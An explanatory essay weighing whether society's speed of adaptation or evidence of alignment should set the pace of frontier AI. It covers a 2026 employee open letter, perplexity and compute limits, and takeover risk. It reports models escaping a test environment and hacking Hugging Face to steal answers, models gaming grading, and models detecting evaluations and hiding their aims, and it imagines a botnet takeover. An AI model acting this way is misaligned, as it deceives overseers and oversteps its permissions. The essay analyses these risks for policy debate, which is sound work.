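# Should society's speed of adaptation set the pace of AI if misalignment is the main risk?

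## Pacing AI, and what a benchmark for pace is

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening, shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The count on the letter's site later reached 1,386. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

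The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in terms of game theory: every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but none can risk being the only one.

It is less clear what the extra time would be for. The signatories warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They also wrote that "society at large" may need to buy time. These are different worries, and the personal comments under the letter differ in the same way. Zachary Kenton, who works on AI oversight at Google, wanted time for alignment research and better oversight methods. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, mentioned time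 to deal with economic and cultural shocks. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, reproduces the companies' endorsements, which also differ. Anthropic wanted pacing "so society can prepare", while OpenAI wrote about the rate of acceleration itself.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to be lethal by default, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could be read in two ways. A member of the public could take it to mean models that sometimes break out of a test environment, while a signatory could mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, since it let people with different fears sign the same text. That seems right as a tactic, but it means the long list of names is good evidence that many insiders want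 a way to slow AI down and very weak evidence about when they would use it.

Two competing benchmarks could set the pace of AI. Under an adaptation benchmark, AI should advance no faster than society can adjust to it. Under a safety benchmark, AI should advance only as fast as evidence shows that people can keep it aligned or under control.

### Misalignment, loss of control and disruption

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The models were trying to get a high score, but OpenAI wanted to know whether they could solve the problems.

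Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. The July episode was not loss of control, because OpenAI could still deactivate the research prototype involved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) imagines a more serious case, in which a swarm of AI agents about as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable takes over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single command. Writing in September 2026, Amodei feared this could happen within 6 to 12 months. Nobody could shut the swarm down if it reinfected machines faster than their owners could clean them.

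Disruption is the harm that rapid change can cause even when AI does what people tell it to. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote under the letter about coding by hand a year earlier. Now Cloud gives high-level instructions to Claude, Anthropic's model, and Claude runs the experiments. Claude is working as intended, and Cloud gets more done. But a programmer whose employer suddenly needs half as many programmers has a serious problem, and making Claude more obedient would not help.

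### How AI research could speed itself up

The letter's main concern was automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI. The resulting loop is also called recursive self-improvement. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, split the work into two skills, software engineering and the "research taste" to decide which experiments are worth running. Models already do much of both. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own coding tool, and that OpenAI had used a model to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. As evidence of research taste, Fist and Khan cite an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time.

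As long as people do most of the research, the wait for the next generation of models depends on how fast people work. Once models do it, a better model can shorten the wait for its own successor. Suppose the next generation takes six months, and each generation halves the time needed for the one after. The waits are then 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on. However many generations follow, the waits never add up to more than twelve months, and the seventh generation arrives within three days of the sixth. (In general, with a first wait $T$ and a shrink factor $r$ below 1, the total is at most $T/(1-r)$.)

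Real research would run into limits before that. Fist and Khan list shortages of computing power and data, diminishing returns to research effort, and the possibility that skills learned on checkable problems, such as mathematics, fail to carry over to messier work. In the toy example, if each round of improvements also takes twice as much work to find, the doubling cancels out the halving, and the wait stays at six months. The same loop could therefore produce an explosion or progress at the usual pace, depending on numbers nobody knows well. Fist and Khan say only that they cannot rule out weekly or daily jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, made in cybersecurity. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond goes much further in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He expects that, with full automation, leaps that used to take three to six months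 would come at least every 24 hours.

There is some evidence that AI progress has begun to accelerate. In November 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for 13 of its models, which measure how well each model predicts text it has not seen, before any further training. Lower scores are better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The faster decline covers less than a year, and the scores alone cannot show what caused it. Amodei, who sees one company's research from the inside, attributes the faster progress since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

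### Benchmark, measure and instrument

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. The definition includes models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a lab could otherwise stop releasing models and continue automating its research.

Any scheme for pacing AI involves a benchmark, a measure and an instrument, and people often argue about one while thinking they are arguing about another. The benchmark is the thing whose progress determines how fast AI may advance. (Elsewhere in the field, "benchmark" usually means a test of AI ability.) The measure tracks how capable AI has become, and the instrument makes developers keep to the limit. On a road, the distance drivers need to stop might justify a speed limit, a radar gun measures their speed, and a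 fine enforces the limit. If the radar gun is faulty, drivers still need the same distance to stop, so the fault is not a reason to change the benchmark.

A proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist contains all three elements. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity as a yardstick that developers could share. Pachocki also suggests that developers commit to not crossing a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone (passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). One such milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In this proposal, the milestone is the benchmark, specifically a safety benchmark, perplexity together with other measurements is the measure, and the commitment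 is the instrument.

The measure is simple to write down. A model reads a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each one given those before it. Log-perplexity is the average surprise:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at values of about 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model's average uncertainty about the next token is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely options.

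Critics quickly found problems with it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. The score also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic argues that such a limit would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning,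 which has alignment problems of its own. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think developers could game the number, though less easily than a looser requirement to write a convincing safety argument.

These are good objections to perplexity, but they don't affect Pachocki's benchmark. Someone could replace perplexity with a broad index of test results and still hold developers back until monitoring improves.

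The instruments for pacing AI vary even more. The AI Futures Project's options include a temporary pause. Another would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. A third would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. In principle, the group prefers a ceiling on risk, which outside assessors would enforce using safety cases, or structured arguments that a system's risk is below a stated level. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have auditors verify how companies use their computing power and then cap the share for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration by a year. Anthropic has adopted a milder rule of its own.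 It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, citing Reuters.

Most of these instruments would work under either benchmark. For example, the AI Futures Project likes the nine-month rule partly because the public would probably get each model before the company used it for internal research, which helps society respond, and partly because the rule delays the point at which a model could sabotage AI research. But neither reason explains why the period should be nine months. It could be based on how long regulators need to react or on how long researchers need to test a model for hidden aims, and those times might be very different.

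### What has to adapt

"Society" is too broad a term for a rule about the pace of AI, because it covers at least labor markets, legislation, expert oversight bodies and emergency response, which adapt at very different speeds.

Labor markets are the slowest to adapt. They adjust as firms change whom they hire, workers retrain and young people choose other careers, and much of that takes years.

Politicians can take a position within days. A week after the letter appeared, US congressman Josh Gottheimer issued a press statement backing it and calling for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026). Passing a law usually takes months or years because it requires drafting, negotiation and votes. Some states had done so, and lawmakers behind three state measures described the summer's incidents as a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Yet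 Hammond observed that summer that no law explicitly prohibited a company from letting a loop of self-improving AI run indefinitely.

Expert oversight bodies can be quick. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published their analysis two days after OpenAI released its data. Building tests that are hard enough for new models is harder. A METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, and Hammond notes that METR cannot evaluate how long models can work on their own beyond about 13 hours. Evaluators may therefore publish quickly and still fall behind in measuring what new models can do.

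Emergency responses take days or weeks. Hugging Face contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Nolan reports that earlier that summer, US export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, without a new statute. A US government program gives defenders 30 days of early access to new models so they can find and fix software flaws before attackers have the same tools.

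If AI may go no faster than all of these can follow, the slowest one sets the pace, and that is almost certainly the labor market. If the rule covers only oversight and emergency response, AI could go much faster, and it would go faster still as those bodies improved. The choice also changes what the rule has to do with misalignment. A successful retraining program for accountants reveals nothing about whether a model is hiding its aims, while a better evaluator might find out. Under the narrow reading the adaptation benchmark comes close to Pachocki's, since "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" is partly a fact about institutions. I suspect

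 that much of the dispute comes from this, with one side hearing "labor markets" where the other means "auditors".

Hammond's argument shows how easy it is to conflate the parts. Hammond writes that when people did all the research, human friction left gaps between models, which gave researchers time to design better tests and alignment techniques and gave society time to adapt and harden its infrastructure. Hammond wants to recreate such gaps artificially. Each gap would serve all these purposes at once but might not be long enough for all of them, so someone has to decide which unfinished work justifies a longer wait.

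Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the letter and wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that most signatories Ball knows want to slow the expected explosion temporarily, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Ball was describing acquaintances, not survey results, and others who favor pacing want a much greater slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause as soon as possible and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Still, if Ball is right about most of the signatories, few of them can want AI held to the speed at which labor markets or legislatures adapt, since these already struggle with today's rate.

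## The case for letting society's adaptation set the pace

Almost nobody defends the adaptation benchmark as an exact rule. The people whose arguments support it disagree about how powerful AI will become, and some don't want to slow AI development at all. But they agree that well-behaved models are not enough, and that much depends on how quickly people and institutions can adjust. OpenAI has held a version of this view since at least 2023.

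### Gradual release

OpenAI's idea was to release imperfect models early and improve them in steps, so that society and AI would develop together. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that a slower takeoff would leave more time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe and "how to adapt". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. But Altman also thought it safest for takeoff to begin soon.

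In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lieberum (2023) tried to reconstruct the reasoning. Neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the case, but they hoped to state it well enough that Altman would recognize it. They start from the claim that a gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one because AI never leaps far past existing safeguards, lawmakers get time to respond, and researchers can use each generation of models to help align the next.

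On this account, a gradual takeoff is more likely if it starts early. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier. All were Western and most took the risks seriously, so they could probably agree to slow down more easily than a larger, more varied group could later. There was also less "compute overhang", meaning computing power that developers could suddenly put into training. If governments banned large training runs for five years while factories kept making chips, the first company to resume might jump several model generations at once.

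Hadshar and Lieberum also argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. During takeoff, safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them. Regulators, who tend to react to things that have already happened, have something to react to. The public gets practice at living with AI, which Hadshar and Lieberum compare to coevolution. So it can make sense to give up time before takeoff in exchange for more time during it.

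In a rough example from a commenter under the post, a six-month pause today takes three months away from takeoff, because hardware keeps improving while the labs wait. The pause then does more harm than good if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter thought that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff was worth ten months before it.

An early start may not lead to a slow takeoff. A third commenter objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. Three years later, the conditions that favored an early start have partly gone. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing their lead in AI to China, where open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) are closing the gap. Even though AI did start early, a slow takeoff depends on an agreement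 that does not yet exist.

Seen this way, Altman's July 2026 remark continues the 2023 strategy. He said the Hugging Face intrusion was the first security breach to feel visceral and had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He then told a podcast that developers may have to pace AI to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

Altman had explained what hardening might involve that April, at a public discussion recorded in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). Altman said that people thinking about AI safety early on assumed the world would contain very few AIs, so aligning those few would be enough. Altman now expects many AIs from many developers. A model that is good at writing code is also good at finding security holes in it, and one company's restraint doesn't stop people from using an open model with the same skill. Altman's example was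 a power plant running software that nobody has understood for 20 years. Someone has to fix that software, preferably with AI's help and before an attacker gets to it. Hardening against biological threats would require rapid treatments and systems that detect new pathogens.

Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher at the same event, suggested a shared database of AI incidents modeled on aviation, where even minor near misses are recorded. If one company's model escapes a test environment, the others could check their own tests for the same flaw.

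This kind of progress is easier to check than progress in the labor market. A utility can find out whether it has patched its control software, and a government can test whether its laboratories would detect a new virus. Altman added that OpenAI would still have to align its own models, which partly answers the objection that these measures don't make any AI system aligned.

However, releasing models gradually doesn't prevent sudden jumps in capability inside a company. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had been in widely used software for nearly two decades. The public learned of that ability only after the model had it, which is one more reason for pacing to cover internal models.

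### Challenges besides alignment

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even if alignment goes perfectly, society would still be in serious trouble if it had not prepared. They reject an "all or nothing" view that is common among people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. On that view, either people fail to align AI and permanently lose power, or they succeed and the AI solves all their other problems.

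MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of change to cause trouble. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated in 2025 that companies could run 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability each year, because the computing power for running them grew about 2.5-fold and the systems became about ten times as efficient. If AI and people contributed equally to research one year, total research effort at these rates would be about 13 times as large the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Progress would be uneven, with mathematics advancing much faster than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

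"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" replays the last century at ten times the speed to show what such rapid technological progress would be like. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy gets 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. People wouldn't think any faster just because technology improved faster, so it would be as if everyone had lived through the original century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

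Many of the challenges they list would arise even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to seize power. New research could produce cheap bioweapons or swarms of drones. Governments would have to decide quickly whether digital minds have rights and who owns resources in space.

Asking an aligned superintelligence what to do would work for many problems, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say. But some problems may arrive before it does, since an AI could be good enough to help design a weapon years before any AI is good enough to neutralize it. Other problems have solutions that are possible only in advance. For example, two rival countries might agree to share power while neither knows which will lead, but once one has an unbeatable lead, it has much less reason to sign.

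Anthropic, which is helping to cause the problem, gives a similar warning about timing in *When AI builds itself*. Its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's AI cannot yet build its own successor unaided, but the company writes that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

All of this is a good reason to care about adaptation even if alignment turns out to be easy, but it is a weaker reason to let adaptation set the pace of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse say explicitly that they are not claiming rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. They recommend spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools for better collective decisions, and removing the bureaucracy that stops governments from using AI. Most of these measures would help society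 adapt faster or prepare better without changing the speed of AI progress.

If a government needs eight years for a reform and has only four, it could try to gain more time or speed up the reform. A speed limit on AI only gains time, and it doesn't guarantee how people will use it. For example, even with ten more years before superintelligence, somebody would still have to negotiate a power-sharing treaty.

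### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also put institutions at the center, but they doubt that AI can compress a century of change into a decade. Prospect magazine contrasted their 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the far more dramatic forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Despite the word "normal" in that title, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect its abilities to keep improving quickly but think its effects will arrive more slowly, because people and organizations have to change first.

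Their essay, which announced a new research organization called STABL, charts opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects on the world. Many AI executives take the potential seriously and ignore the bottlenecks. According to Kapoor and colleagues, so do some of the industry's harshest critics, which is why those critics focus on slowing the models down. Other people take the bottlenecks seriously and treat existing jobs, professions and rules as fixed. The three place themselves in the "missing" quadrant, which is for people who take both seriously.

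Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs, so skeptics doubt the optimists' claim that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptics about the trials, but they also ask how to make drug testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with people who expect superintelligence mainly about whether such bottlenecks will hold. Someone who expects a superintelligence to outthink every regulator and competitor has little reason to study how long trials take. Kapoor and colleagues also distrust the usual evidence for recursive self-improvement. Most tests of it use tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, and the researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When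 they first evaluated AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

That result is real, but research can speed up a lot before AI can do all of it alone. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI research had accelerated over the past year and that AI had caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share was below half after accounting for the extra computing power Anthropic gave its researchers. Even at that lower share, AI would be noticeably speeding up its own development, whether or not it can write an acceptable paper.

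Disagreement about superintelligence also leads to different defenses. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of protections, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part today and say it "must become central". Altman, who does expect superintelligence, reached much the same conclusion about software and pathogens. The case for resilience is stronger because it doesn't depend on who is right about how far AI will go.

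It is less clear that Kapoor and colleagues help the case for an adaptation benchmark. They grant that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they criticize people who make the status quo a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their theory also makes a speed limit partly redundant. If hospitals take ten years to reorganize around AI, its effect on hospitals will take ten years to arrive even if no one slows the models.

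But bottlenecks mostly delay uses of AI that somebody has to adopt, such as a diagnostic system that a hospital can refuse to buy. Hugging Face never agreed to let OpenAI's models into its servers, and adopting new technology slowly would not have kept them out. Slow adoption does not protect society from harms like that one. Society needs defenses that are ready in time, and a speed limit on AI might provide that time.

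### A speed limit in numbers

A writer argued online in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, that the economy can absorb a shock only if it arrives slowly enough. Prices, contracts and careers take time to change. Until they have changed, in the writer's view, a second breakthrough adds risk and brings no extra benefit.

The author guesses that society needs 5 to 10 years to absorb a shock as large as the original ChatGPT. The guess is based on how long such changes usually take: students spend three to six years at university, workers change jobs every five to ten years, and large government projects take two to ten. On that basis, the author proposes that the computing power behind the largest training runs should grow by no more than 58% a year (0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of $10^{0.2} \approx 1.58$), which would double it every 18 months. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research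 group Epoch AI, first suggested the figure.

On that schedule OpenAI would have released GPT-4 in March 2029 instead of March 2023. The author thinks the world would have lost almost nothing, because firms were still working out what to do with the previous model.

Readers raised two good objections to the argument. Companies can skip models, just as some poor countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, so they needn't go through an adjustment period for each one. Some benefits also arrive within weeks. A programmer with a better model can write better software the same month, even if their employer takes years to reorganize. The author replied that GPT-3.5 might shift 10% of labor and GPT-4 another 4%, and that spreading those shifts over years would be better than having them in three months. These percentages are guesses too, but the reply is somewhat persuasive. It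 shows that the argument is about avoiding shocks, and that the stronger claim, that faster AI brings no benefit, is wrong.

A deeper problem is that the limit applies to computing power, while what society has to absorb is capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Write $C$ for the number of operations in a training run and $A$ for how efficiently the developer uses them. What matters is roughly the effective compute, $E = C \times A$. Multiplying factors means adding orders of magnitude, so the yearly growth rates $g$ obey

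$$g_E = g_C + g_A$$

The proposal limits compute growth, $g_C$, to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year but does not limit efficiency growth, $g_A$. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude. Effective compute would then grow by 0.98 orders of magnitude a year, or about 9.5-fold, instead of the intended 1.58-fold. Progress that the proposal was meant to spread over five to ten years would reach society in one or two.

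Other estimates are lower. MacAskill and Moorhouse used a figure of about threefold a year for training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. They found a 12-fold gain in efficiency from better data and 3.7-fold from better models. Multiplied, these give about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

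| Estimate of efficiency gains | Gain per year | Growth in effective compute under the 58% limit | Change in training compute needed to stay on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 9.5-fold a year | 74% less each year |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 3-fold | 4.8-fold a year | 47% less each year |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 3-fold a year | 16% less each year |

The limit fails on all of these estimates. To hold effective compute to the target, developers would have to shrink their training runs every year, by about three quarters on the highest estimate.

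Recent disclosures from Anthropic also support this. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms, more than additional computing power, had driven the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The 2023 proposal would have allowed training runs of about $10^{25}$ operations by now. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run of that size in late 2026 would be equivalent to roughly 270 times GPT-4's original training. The proposal would not have permitted GPT-4 itself until more than two years later.

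That comparison probably exaggerates, because efficiency gains depend partly on growing computing power. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was about six times as efficient as an older design in training runs of $10^{15}$ operations and about 28 times at $10^{17}$. Developers would have gained less from inventing it if they had kept their runs small. A limit on computing power would therefore also slow efficiency gains, by an unknown amount. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects that the effect on companies' own figures is small, because they probably measure progress every few months, and computing power changes less in that time. Patel and Han used only small models and still found gains large enough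 to break the limit.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations could miss capable models. He also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold one tenth as high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the low training figures Anthropic disclosed "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user pointed out that only "most" Claude models were said to fall below $10^{26}$, so the strongest ones may have used more, and such monitoring might still catch the models that matter most.

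Computing power hasn't become irrelevant either. Kaplan still describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli borrows a simple model of this from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Suppose AI agents multiply a company's research labor by ten. Progress becomes ten times as fast if the company's computing power for research also grows tenfold, but only about 3.5 times as fast if that computing power stays fixed. A cap on a company's total computing power for research would therefore restrain it much more than a cap on the size of one training run.

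Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose what such a cap should cover. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities research, since companies would otherwise relabel their work to escape the limit. They would exempt some safety research and product development. They would also exempt giving outsiders access to models, partly because it spreads information about what the models can do, which should appeal to anyone who wants society to keep up.

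A better cap would still rely on the estimate of 5 to 10 years, which is a guess about degrees and careers and may not apply to a power company's old software or a treaty between rivals. The 2023 proposal tracks AI's growth but assumes society's pace of adaptation. Someone following the adaptation benchmark would have to check whether society was adapting, and slow AI further if it was not. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure AI's specific benefits and harms and the disruption of labor markets, which would at least give such a rule some data to use.

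## The objection that adaptation does not make AI aligned

Suppose those data existed and showed that unemployment was low, hospitals had reorganized around AI, and power companies had patched their software. Daniel Kokotajlo would still expect a catastrophe if the AI systems had the wrong aims. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, he ranks loss of control first among the five problems with building superintelligence that worry him most. The others, in order, are the concentration of power in a few companies or governments, a world war started by countries that fear falling behind, job loss, and misuse by terrorists and criminals. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people.

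His reasons are mostly about speed. People have some control over today's models because the models aren't that smart and researchers have had time to learn how they fail. During a fast takeoff, researchers would rely on AI systems to summarize work they could no longer follow. Those systems might use a design that another AI had invented the week before.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its foundation's board, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 with a similar warning, saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him defining a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and being in charge, with even the US president no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thinks the chance of this is "something like a coin flip"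 if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, he told Patel (2026) that the risk over the next year alone looks more like 10% than 1%.

Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He expects better grading to help for a few more generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

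Nobody can calculate these probabilities from data, and other experts give much lower ones. But if Kokotajlo and Christiano are even roughly right, any benchmark for pace should be judged mainly by its effect on the risk of misalignment.

### Four combinations

Society can adapt or fail to adapt, and researchers can solve alignment or fail to solve it, which gives four combinations.

| | Alignment solved | Alignment not solved |
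|---|---|---|
| **Society adapted** | People get the benefits of AI and can handle the side effects | Life goes smoothly until AI systems act on aims of their own |
| **Society not adapted** | AI obeys its owners, but jobs, laws and the balance of power can't keep up | Disruption, and a risk of losing control as well |

The choice between society's adaptation and alignment as the benchmark matters only when one problem is solved and the other isn't. If both are solved, developers could go ahead under either benchmark, and if neither is, they would have to wait.

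A country could pay a generous income to everyone who loses a job to AI and have clear laws about who is liable when AI causes harm. Under a broad adaptation benchmark, its companies could then build the next model, but nothing the country has done shows whether that model would be honest. Adapting might even make a misaligned model more dangerous, because a country that runs its hospitals, power grid and army on AI has given the model more to control. Patching old software does help, because it leaves any attacker, human or AI, with fewer ways in, but it doesn't change the model's goals.

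In the opposite case, where AI is obedient but society is unprepared, the damage could also be permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that somebody could use an obedient superintelligence to seize power. A safety benchmark alone wouldn't prevent that.

Kokotajlo's own plan sets separate limits for misalignment and for destabilizing economic growth. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by his AI Futures Project, the US and China agree to slow AI progress and then halt it at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, so that researchers can work on alignment. Companies can still copy the AIs, so the number of AI workers keeps growing. The economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments worry that such growth is destabilizing, so they limit it to one doubling a year by capping computing power and robots through permits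 that companies can trade.

The scenario is a recommendation, and real events could go very differently. But it shows how AI could stop getting smarter for years while society changed faster than ever. Society could also settle down while alignment remains unsolved.

The four combinations show that successful adaptation isn't evidence of alignment, which is enough to rule out a benchmark based only on jobs, laws and public services. They don't show that adaptation is useless against misalignment, because adaptation and alignment can affect each other even though they are different things. Better regulators, for example, might make companies do more alignment work.

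### Failures that stay hidden

Societies usually adapt to a technology by learning from mistakes with it. A bridge collapses, engineers find out why, and the next bridge is stronger. This works only if people notice the failure, survive it and understand what caused it.

Kokotajlo thinks misaligned AI could make this process fail from the start. A smart model that understands its own situation might realize that its aims differ from what its developers wanted and hide the difference until it no longer needs to, so there would be no small accidents to learn from. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says models can already tell when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants.

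A made-up example shows how much this weakens a test. Suppose developers think there is a 30% chance that a new model is misaligned. An aligned model would pass their test 95% of the time. A misaligned model that can't recognize the test would pass 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 8%:

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 0.08$$

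But if a misaligned model can recognize the test and also passes 95% of the time, the chance stays at 30%. Repeating the test doesn't change that.

Training models on short tasks is weak protection against their hiding a long-term plan. One argument for it is that companies train models on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, and taking over the world would take longer, so models wouldn't learn to try. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, calls this argument completely wrong in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He says a model could spend a week outlining a plan that takes several years, and each piece of the plan might also take less than a week. His reply doesn't show that any model has such a plan.

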